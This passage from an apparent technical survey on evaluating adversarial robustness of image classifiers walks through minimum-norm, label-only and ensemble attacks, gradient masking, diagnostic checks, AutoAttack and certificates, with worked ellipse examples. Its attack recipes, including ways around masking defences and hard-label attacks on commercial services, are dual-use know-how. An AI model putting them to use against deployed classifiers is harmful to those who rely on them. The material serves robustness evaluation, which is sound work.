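Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remove the condition on the model's answer and add a penalty for failing to meet it. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

with

g(x′) = max( max over k ≠ t of Zₖ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

where Zₖ is the logit for class k. The penalty g is the amount by which the strongest other class beats the target, and it falls to zero once the target draws level. The constant c sets how much closing that gap is worth in extra distance.

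The ellipse example illustrates the effect of c when the gap is the score z. At c = 0.1, the minimum is at (1.82, 1.43), where the score is 7.5, so the attack fails. At c = 0.4, the minimum is at (1.43, 0.77) and the attack still fails, with a score of 0.4. When c reaches about 0.443, the minimum reaches the boundary at the point closest to the original input. It stays there for any larger c, because the penalty is already zero and moving further would only add distance.

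Any large constant c would work in that case, but in a real network a large c makes the first steps reduce the penalty rather than the distance, and the search can then settle in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They run the whole optimisation, raise c if it failed, lower c if it succeeded, and repeat. On MNIST, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but with larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

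The choice of penalty turned out to matter a great deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven on 1,000 random cases. When they built the gap from probabilities instead of logits and changed nothing else, success against randomly chosen target classes fell from 100% to 44%. A penalty based on cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer, at an average of 4.35 against 3.47. (They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is hard to square with their own table, where three penalties based on probabilities failed on about half of these cases.)

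Their explanation is that softmax flattens the slope near a confidently classified image. On the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit changes almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve. For one penalty they rejected, the slope was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to get the search moving is far too large near the boundary, so no single value works at both ends. For a penalty based on the target's probability, the search needed an average constant of a million.

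Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner achieve this by optimising a new variable w, which can take any value, and setting each altered pixel to

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result is always a valid pixel. Projecting after every step worked about as well in their tests. Clipping the pixels inside the objective was worse, because the gradient was zero for any pixel that had drifted outside the range, so gradient descent could not bring it back.

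The attack returns an input that only just reaches the target class. To get a more confident mistake, the attacker can replace the 0 in g with a negative number, −κ, so that the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by κ. The objective is also easy to extend, since the attacker can add a term for any other requirement that has a gradient. The attack takes a lot of computing time. Carlini and Wagner's comparison used 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack, which is reasonable for studying a few images closely.

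### DeepFool and the ellipse

DeepFool is much faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear, jump to where the boundary would then be, and repeat from the new point until the answer changes. With two classes and a score z, each step is the formula for a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights:

r = −z(x) · ∇z(x) / ‖∇z(x)‖²

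On the ellipse, ∇z = (2x₁, 8x₂). At (2, 2) the score is 16 and the gradient is (4, 16), whose squared length is 272. The first step is therefore −(16/272)(4, 16) = (−0.24, −0.94), which leads to (1.765, 1.059). The search then continues as follows:

| Steps taken | Point | Score | Gradient | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 16 | (4, 16) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | (3.53, 8.47) | 0.970 |
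| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.547 | (3.23, 5.57) | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.023 | (3.14, 4.99) | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | (3.14, 4.96) | 1.446 |

The score falls quickly but never becomes negative. For this function, the score left after a step (r₁, r₂) is exactly r₁² + 4r₂², the part that the linear approximation leaves out. This is always positive, so the points approach the ellipse from outside without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to get across. Here that gives (1.561, 0.592), which is inside the ellipse, at a distance of 1.475.

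Even without the extra 2%, DeepFool's distance of 1.446 is longer than the true minimum of 1.419. More steps would not help, since the search has already converged. The result is too long because each step minimises the distance from the current point to the approximate boundary, and after the first step the current point is no longer (2, 2). At the start, the gradient is four times as steep in x₂ as in x₁, so the first step goes almost straight down. The gradient then turns as the point moves around the curve, and later steps go more to the left, but they do not undo the early drop.

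At the closest boundary point, the line back to the start must be perpendicular to the boundary, or else sliding along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient is also perpendicular to the boundary, so the perturbation and the gradient should be parallel. They are parallel at (1.39, 0.72) but about 15 degrees apart at DeepFool's endpoint, where sliding up and to the left along the ellipse would bring the point closer to (2, 2).

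Even a 2% error would be enough for DeepFool to wrongly report that the input is safe at a budget of 1.43. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the current class's logit by the Euclidean length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. It steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, then recomputes all the estimates. For ℓ∞ distance, it divides instead by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient difference.

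In the original experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. These figures somewhat overstate DeepFool's advantage, because the fast gradient sign method had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS, the method of Szegedy and colleagues, is fairer. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found perturbations of nearly equal size, but DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

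A crude estimate of the distance can also reverse a conclusion about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. When they measured robustness with that same method, the benefit looked larger than it did with DeepFool, and a loss of robustness after the first round of extra training did not show up. DeepFool is useful for a quick first estimate over many images, but later attacks find shorter perturbations.

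### Adjusting the norm during the search

To slide along the boundary, an attack has to keep track of both the model's answer and the distance from the original input. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, do this by running PGD with a budget that changes at every step. Their attack, called FMN, uses the gap between the true class's logit and the best rival's. The gap is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. Each round first updates the budget ε:

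1. If the search has not yet found a misclassified input, ε becomes the current size of δ plus an estimate of the remaining distance, which is the gap divided by the size of its gradient. On the ellipse, the first ε is 16/16.49 = 0.97, the length of DeepFool's first step.
2. If the current input is misclassified, the attack records it if it is the closest so far and shrinks ε by a small fraction.
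3. If the current input is classified correctly but an earlier one was not, ε grows by a small fraction.

The attack then takes a gradient step to lower the gap, and projects δ back to size ε. The step size and the fraction by which ε changes both decrease over the run, so the input moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

This procedure can correct DeepFool's error. Suppose the search has reached (1.569, 0.620) and cut ε to 1.43. A gradient step of length 1 overshoots to (1.03, −0.23). Shrinking the perturbation to length 1.43 brings the input back to (1.43, 0.69), where the score is −0.06 and the model's answer is B. This point is closer to the original input than the one DeepFool found. Repeated rounds move it further along the ellipse until the gradient and the perturbation are parallel.

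On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, with a limit of 1,000 passes through the model and the same settings for every image, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.42 for FMN and 5.15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The limit puts Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage because it has to start again for each value of c. Still, the result shows that stopping a slow attack early can be misleading, in this case making the network look more than three times as robust as it is. FMN also beat PGD at finding misclassified inputs within a fixed distance, the task PGD is designed for. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. FMN did less well on some robust models, where Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image slow the first steps.

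Scionis and colleagues combined FMN's changing budget with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. Their attack, APGDmin (July 2026), makes the same first estimate of the distance as FMN, then moves ε towards the best size found so far after a success and increases it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to ε. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve its step size and resume from the closest adversarial example, so that a run that has moved away from that example doesn't waste its remaining steps.

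They also tested which minimum-norm attacks are worth the computing time. A selection procedure divided 12,000 forward and backward passes among seven attacks, always choosing the one that most reduced the distances per extra pass on a set of 17 robust models. APGDmin received 75% of the passes for ℓ1 and about 63% for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, half went to PDGD, which adjusts the weight of its penalty during the search instead of restarting for each value. For ℓ0, 71% went to σ-zero, which is designed to change few pixels. These shares depend on which attacks were tested, and the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool were not among them, but they are a sensible guide to where to start.

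Fixed-budget attacks are still competitive, at least for ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues compared their combination of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, at AutoAttack's usual budgets on 13 models not used in the selection. For ℓ2, the combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, but for ℓ∞, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more.

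### Which wrong class to aim for

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. The choice of target can greatly affect how far the attack moves the input. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.94 to the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 to a random one and 6.03 to the hardest.

Targeting a specific class can help even when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. An untargeted search usually moves towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it may not find a close misclassified input in that direction. Running a separate search towards each of several classes makes the attack explore other directions. The attacker then keeps the closest misclassified input from all the searches, even if it was classified as "fox" in a search aimed at "wolf". Carlini and Wagner regard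 the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target.

Trying all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take too long, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine other classes with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) argue in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that this picks the wrong classes. Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the current class's, and the gap shrinks by 1 for each unit the input moves. A second class's logit is 3 below, but its gap shrinks by 3 per unit. The input must move 2 units to reach the first class and only 1 to reach the second, even though the second has a lower logit.

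Their method, MALT, therefore ranks classes by the same ratio as DeepFool, the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient difference. DeepFool recalculates it at every step, whereas MALT calculates it once, at the original image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits. It then runs Auto-PGD against the best nine. (The formula printed for the linear case lacks an absolute value. Taken literally, it would select the most distant class.)

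MALT fooled robust ImageNet models on every image where AutoAttack succeeded and on a few more. One success came from targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit and another from targeting the 52nd, neither of which AutoAttack's targeted attacks would have tried. The extra successes lowered robust accuracy very little, from 59.90% to 59.84% on one model, but MALT ran about five times faster. For diagnosis, MALT's ranking of classes may be more useful than the speed or the extra successes, because it shows that the class across the nearest boundary need not be the model's second choice.

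Ranking classes at the original image makes sense only if the gradients are still roughly the same at the boundary. Melamed and colleagues justify this assumption with a result from Bubeck and colleagues on random two-layer networks. For an input of length √d, where d is the number of input values, the gradient of such a network changes by only a small fraction of its own size when the input moves by much less than √d. The perturbation that flips the answer is far shorter than √d. A network can therefore be almost linear over the distance an attack covers, even though it is exactly linear in tiny regions and thoroughly non-linear between one photograph and another.

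Trained networks could behave differently. Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but only for movements at right angles to that subspace. They also measured how much the gradient changed in trained robust models as they moved images in 100 small steps to the edge of the usual ℓ∞ budget. It hardly changed in random directions. It changed more in adversarial directions, because small deviations added up along the way. The average change was about the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 classes, although ImageNet pictures have almost 50 times as many input values. The theory predicts that the change should shrink as d grows, so these networks match it only loosely. A loose match is enough for MALT, which only needs the order of the classes to stay the same along the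 way, but an attack that used the gradient to find the exact endpoint would need a much closer one.

### Searching with labels alone

Everything so far requires the model's gradients, and a company that offers a classifier online may reveal nothing except the winning class. A label-only attack can still measure the distance to the boundary in any one direction. It moves far enough for the label to change, then halves the interval between the last correct answer and the first wrong one until the interval is short enough. Written as a function of the direction v, this distance is

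d(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + rv) ≠ y

Finding a better direction is harder. One family of attacks, which includes HopSkipJump, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Starting from a point on the boundary, it tries many tiny random nudges and checks the label after each. It then averages the nudges, reversing those that don't lead to the wrong class. The parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel because they have little effect on the label, while the parts that point across it add up. The average approximates the direction that the gradient would have given.

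On the ellipse, suppose the attacker first tries the diagonal from (2, 2) towards (0, 0). The label changes at (0.89, 0.89), a distance of 1.56 from (2, 2). With enough nudges, the attacker estimates that the direction into class B there is about (−0.24, −0.97). A step of length 0.5 that way leads to (0.77, 0.41). Searching from there back towards (2, 2) finds the boundary again at (1.10, 0.83), a distance of 1.47. Further rounds would bring the distance closer to 1.419, and none of the rounds needs a gradient from the model.

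Sign-OPT adjusts the direction v directly. It typically draws 200 random changes to v and checks whether each would shorten or lengthen the distance to the boundary. Each check needs only one label, because if the input at the old distance along the new direction is already misclassified, the boundary is closer in that direction. Sign-OPT then estimates the gradient of the distance by adding the changes that lengthen it and subtracting those that shorten it, and moves v against that gradient.

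Both methods need many labels when an image has thousands of pixels. For ℓ∞, an attack called RayS assumes that every pixel moves by the same amount and searches only for the signs, instead of estimating a direction. It starts with all plus signs, flips the signs of half of the pixels, and keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer. It then does the same with the other half, followed by quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

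Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, show that this kind of sign flipping gradually recovers the sign of the gradient. They also show that random guessing is impractical. By their bound, an attacker would need to try about 15 trillion random sign patterns to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of just 0.1 to the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. However, an attack does not need all the signs. In earlier work that they cite, the correct signs for the 20–30% of pixels with the largest slopes were enough to succeed on more than 70% of images.

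The attack by Liu and colleagues improves on RayS in two ways. It chooses the first pattern using the frequencies in the original image, meaning how much of the image is broad shading and how much is fine detail, and prior knowledge of which frequencies classifiers are sensitive to. This uses no queries, and the pattern lies closer to the gradient's sign than random noise does. The attack then flips groups of pixels that follow the shapes in that pattern. RayS instead cuts the image into equal blocks, and a block may mix pixels that should flip with pixels that should not, so the harm from flipping some cancels the benefit of flipping others. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks on ordinary classifiers, adversarially trained classifiers and commercial services, especially when the attacker is limited to few queries.

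The distance such an attack finds is still a valid upper bound, but it is usually looser. The search covers only perturbations that change every pixel equally, and the labels give little information about which of these is best. Someone who has the weights would normally use a gradient method first. A label-only search is worth adding if the gradients seem unreliable, because it does not use them.

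## Checking whether a closer failure was missed

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, so finding a misclassified input at distance 1.4 does not rule out one at 0.3. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can likewise be too high for the images tested, but not too low, because an image counts as safe whenever the attack fails to find a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

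Good attacks have missed closer failures. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) built an attack that does not use gradient descent, for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. They measured robust accuracy that was similar to or significantly lower than what PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave, so those two attacks had made some models look more robust than they were.

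### When the gradient misleads the search

Some searches would find a closer misclassified input if they ran longer. Others fail because of gradient masking, in which misclassified inputs exist nearby but the model's gradients stall the search or send it in the wrong direction. Such a model looks robust to gradient-based attacks but is still fragile.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits the designers had set.

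One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding is a step function, so its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, and backpropagating through it gives no useful gradient. The designers combined it with adversarial training and attacked the network with their own method for discrete inputs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 grey levels out of 255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. This made each gradient slightly wrong, but the errors mattered little over many steps, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too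 weak.

Randomness causes a different problem, because each gradient describes only one random version of the classifier, and a perturbation that fools this version may not fool the next. Another of the defences resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, which is called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Against a defence that randomly switched off units inside the network, averaging over ten draws per step was enough.

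Newer randomised defences target the averaging itself. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) put four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and train them so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. They report 74.3% accuracy on one ImageNet classifier under AutoAttack when the attacker doesn't know about the filters, and gains over other defences when the attacker does. They argue that this is not masking because every filter is differentiable, but a gradient can exist and still be a poor guide for an attack. Their theorem limits how well a perturbation made for one filter works on the others, but it doesn't cover one made for all four together. Conflicting gradients would make such a perturbation hard to find even if it were small, so a large distance measured on a model like this is less trustworthy than usual.

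Masking can also appear in a model that nobody has tried to defend. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles from blank ones on scanned ballots, which is so easy that most of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. For one mark, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". Softmax turns this gap into a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ for "blank", which the computer rounds to zero, and exactly 1 for "mark". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

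p − y

where p lists the probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. Here that gives (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies by this result at every earlier layer, so the gradient for every pixel is zero as well. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and a usable gradient. Its probability for "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is tiny but not zero, and an ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the slopes.

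For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubble images tested. The network kept 100% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, even when the attack could change every pixel from black to white. When Mahmood and colleagues instead used the difference between the two logits as the loss, which avoids softmax, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget. Some of the apparent robustness was real, since the network still classified 92% of the images correctly under the better loss when each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels.

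In 2013, flat outputs stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF classifiers. This looks like an earlier case of gradient masking in classifiers without a defence than the one reported by Mahmood and colleagues, who believe they are the first to observe it.

Rounding can spoil a search before the gradient reaches exactly zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the gap between the two highest logits. As the gap widens, the gradient shrinks and the rounding error becomes a larger share of it. They divide all the logits by this gap and multiply them by a constant before computing cross-entropy, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. With a constant of 1, which an earlier version of the method used, the ballot logits become 0.50 and −0.50, the probability of "mark" falls to 0.73,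 and the gradient is no longer zero. Yu and colleagues derive a better constant from their analysis of the errors.

### Five checks on a search

A large measured distance can mean that the model is robust or that the attack got stuck before finding a closer misclassified input. A few experiments that take little compute can reveal a stuck attack, and it makes sense to start with the crudest.

One way to test an attack is to give it a very large budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on identical images. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is failing, and its failure at smaller budgets is no evidence of robustness. The ballot network's 100% accuracy at the full range of pixel values is the worst possible result on this test.

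The next check is to measure accuracy at several budgets. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so as the budget grows, the highest loss should never fall and accuracy should never rise. When Mahmood and colleagues used cross-entropy to attack a ResNet-20 that they had also trained on harder marks, they measured an accuracy of 17% at 4 grey levels, 30% at 8 and 65% at 16. Attacking with the logit difference showed that the true accuracy was 0% at all three. Plotting the loss for a single image during one attack also helps. If the loss doesn't mostly climb, the step size may be too large.

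The third check compares the attack with cruder ones. An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so a white-box attack (one that uses the weights) should beat random noise, label-only searches and perturbations transferred from another model. An attack with many steps should also beat one with a single step. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding failed this check, because perturbations made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

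*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends making this comparison image by image, because an attack can do better on average and still miss failures that a cruder search finds. For transfer attacks, it suggests using a source model as similar as possible to the one under study, such as the same network without its defence, and choosing perturbed images that the source model misclassifies with high confidence. The comparison is less informative for randomised models, because they also defeat many gradient-free attacks. For these models, the guide advises first fixing the random choice to a single value. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason, and the attack probably has a fault.

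A fourth check tests the gradient directly. Raise one pixel by a small amount h, then lower it by h, and compare the slope

[L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

with the value of ∂L/∂xᵢ from backpropagation. (Here heᵢ is a change of h to pixel i alone.) A few dozen pixels will do. A clear mismatch points to a programming error or to a step in the model that backpropagation cannot handle. Agreement is less reassuring than it seems. For the saturated ballot network both numbers are zero, since the loss itself has been rounded to zero, so it is better to run the test on the logits. With thermometer encoding, both numbers are again zero if h is 0.001. With h = 0.05, a pixel at 0.66 passes 0.7, its seventh digit changes from 0 to 1, and the loss can jump. Trying several values of h therefore distinguishes a function that is really flat from a staircase.

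The final check is to double the number of steps and add random starting points. Neither should change the result much, and doing one doesn't replace doing the other. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. The second evaluation used only 1,000 test images, so chance may account for part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

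According to the guide, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8 grey levels, though one case needed a million. A result that has stopped changing may still be poor, so the step size needs varying as well as the number of steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early, at a lower loss than a version that shortens its steps as it goes.

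An attack that fails any of these checks is faulty, but one that passes them all may still have missed a closer failure. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers had come to treat five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, most of which appear among the checks above, as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs miss some existing cases of masking and so are not sufficient, particularly for defences that inject noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might be incomplete. After running the checks, an evaluator still needs to consider how the particular model could defeat the attack, and design a search that avoids that problem.

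### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every model takes skill, and people who have just built a defence are badly placed to do it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits
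- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image

Square Attack is there partly as insurance against gradient masking. The new loss deals with saturation. If someone multiplies all the logits by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but the probabilities move to 0 and 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective, until they divided the logits by a constant. Their untargeted loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, builds the division in:

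DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 10 and 4, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −0.25. The loss turns positive when another class takes the lead. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator. (A ballot classifier has only two classes and so no z₃, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept just the numerator.)

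Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

Most of the improvement over plain PGD seems to come from the loss. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy under the best ordinary version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with DLR. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%. Carlini and Wagner's simpler logit-difference loss did about as well as DLR on average, but was sometimes up to 21 points worse on individual models.

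Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences at the time and listed the best known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's. Where the best known accuracy is lower, someone has found failures that AutoAttack missed.

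### The best result from a pool of attacks

AutoAttack gives one number at one budget. A robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against every budget, using the distances from a minimum-norm attack. To pool several attacks, take the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Suppose attacks A and B search around four images that the model classifies correctly:

| Image | Distance from A | Distance from B | Smaller distance |
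|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At a budget of 0.6, A gives a robust accuracy of 75% and B gives 100%, so A is the stronger attack. At 1.6, A gives 50% and B gives 25%, so B is stronger. The combined distances give 75% and 25%, matching the stronger attack at each budget.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turn the comparison into a score. They find the budget ε₀ at which the combined curve reaches zero, here 2.0, and measure the area under each attack's curve up to that point. With ρ(0) for the accuracy on unaltered images, the optimality of an attack is

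(ρ(0)ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − area for the combined curve)

In the example, the area is the average distance, with any distance above 2.0 counted as 2.0. It is 1.375 for A, 1.325 for B and 1.25 for the two combined. A scores (2.0 − 1.375)/(2.0 − 1.25), or 83%, and B scores 90%. An attack that found nothing would score 0%.

Cinà and colleagues used this index to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞. None reached 100%, so even the best attack for each norm missed some closer failures that other attacks found.

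The software mattered as much as the algorithm, so even a well-known attack's implementation needs checking. The original ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while a version from a popular library scored 26%. The library used five random starts instead of one, and so used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original Auto-PGD code scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library's version. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the other version used DLR. One implementation of the BB attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the distance, a failure that testing with a huge budget exposes.

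Scionis and colleagues used the same index to build their combination of minimum-norm attacks. They call the combined curve for the whole pool the attack frontier. AutoAttack doesn't return minimal distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points into a curve. On the 13 models held out from the selection, the combination's optimality matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. Most differences were small. The largest was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where robust accuracy at the usual budget was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the combination. AutoAttack had therefore missed a failure within the budget for at least 4.8% of the images.

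The ranking of two models can change with the perturbation budget because their accuracy curves can cross. Under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.1% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more accurate. Under ℓ∞, each of the ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places across the range of budgets.

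To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model achieves on each image, draw the curve for an imaginary model with those distances, and divide each real model's area by the imaginary model's area. The two CIFAR-10 models then score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%. A high rank under one norm doesn't guarantee a high rank under another. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 for ℓ∞ ranked 16th for ℓ2. The index still involves an implicit choice about budgets, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the imaginary model fails completely, and some of those budgets may be large enough to change an image's true class.

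Both indices are relative to the attacks in the pool. If all the attacks stall for the same reason, the best of them still scores close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and so can't fairly evaluate models with masked gradients.

They also suggest a shortcut, which relies on the pool more than it appears to. Extra passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, you can reject the new model without running more passes. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it does not prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model may have closer failures that 12,000 passes did not find. To prove that the established model is more robust, you would need a distance within which it has no failures.

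### Proving that no closer failure exists

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every perturbation up to some size. That size is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure, and the size of the smallest successful perturbation an attack has found is an upper bound.

The simplest certificate uses a limit on how fast the model can change. Let g(x) be the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. If g never changes by more than K for each unit that the input moves, K is a Lipschitz constant of g, and no perturbation shorter than

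g(x) / K

can close the gap. With a gap of 2 and K = 4, every input within 0.5 of x gets the same answer.

The hard part is finding a small K. A common shortcut is to multiply the limits for the separate layers. Suppose the first layer can at most double the distance between two inputs, and the gap changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in that layer's output. Then K = 4 is safe. But the changes that the first layer doubles may barely affect the gap. If so, the real limit is well below 4 and the real distance is well above 0.5. The shortcut makes this kind of error at every layer, and the errors multiply in a deep network.

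A limit that holds only near the input can be tighter. In the ellipse example, the slope of the score has no overall limit, but within 0.72 of the starting input (2, 2) it never exceeds about 22.2. The score starts at 16, and a move of 0.72 can lower it by at most 0.72 × 22.2, or just under 16, so such a move cannot reach the boundary. DeepFool's result showed that the boundary is at most 1.446 away, so the true distance, 1.419, is between 0.72 and 1.446. The lower bound is about half the true distance because it assumes that the score falls at the steepest possible rate all the way.

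Exact verification can close that gap. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once you know the state of every unit, the network is a linear function. For an ℓ∞ budget, you can then check whether any permitted input gets a wrong answer by solving a standard linear program. A verifier has to cover every combination of states that could occur within the budget, but it can skip units that never switch. For example, if a unit's input stays between 0.2 and 0.9 for all permitted perturbations, the unit is always on. With 100 units that might switch, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so the verifier must rule out huge groups of them at once to finish.

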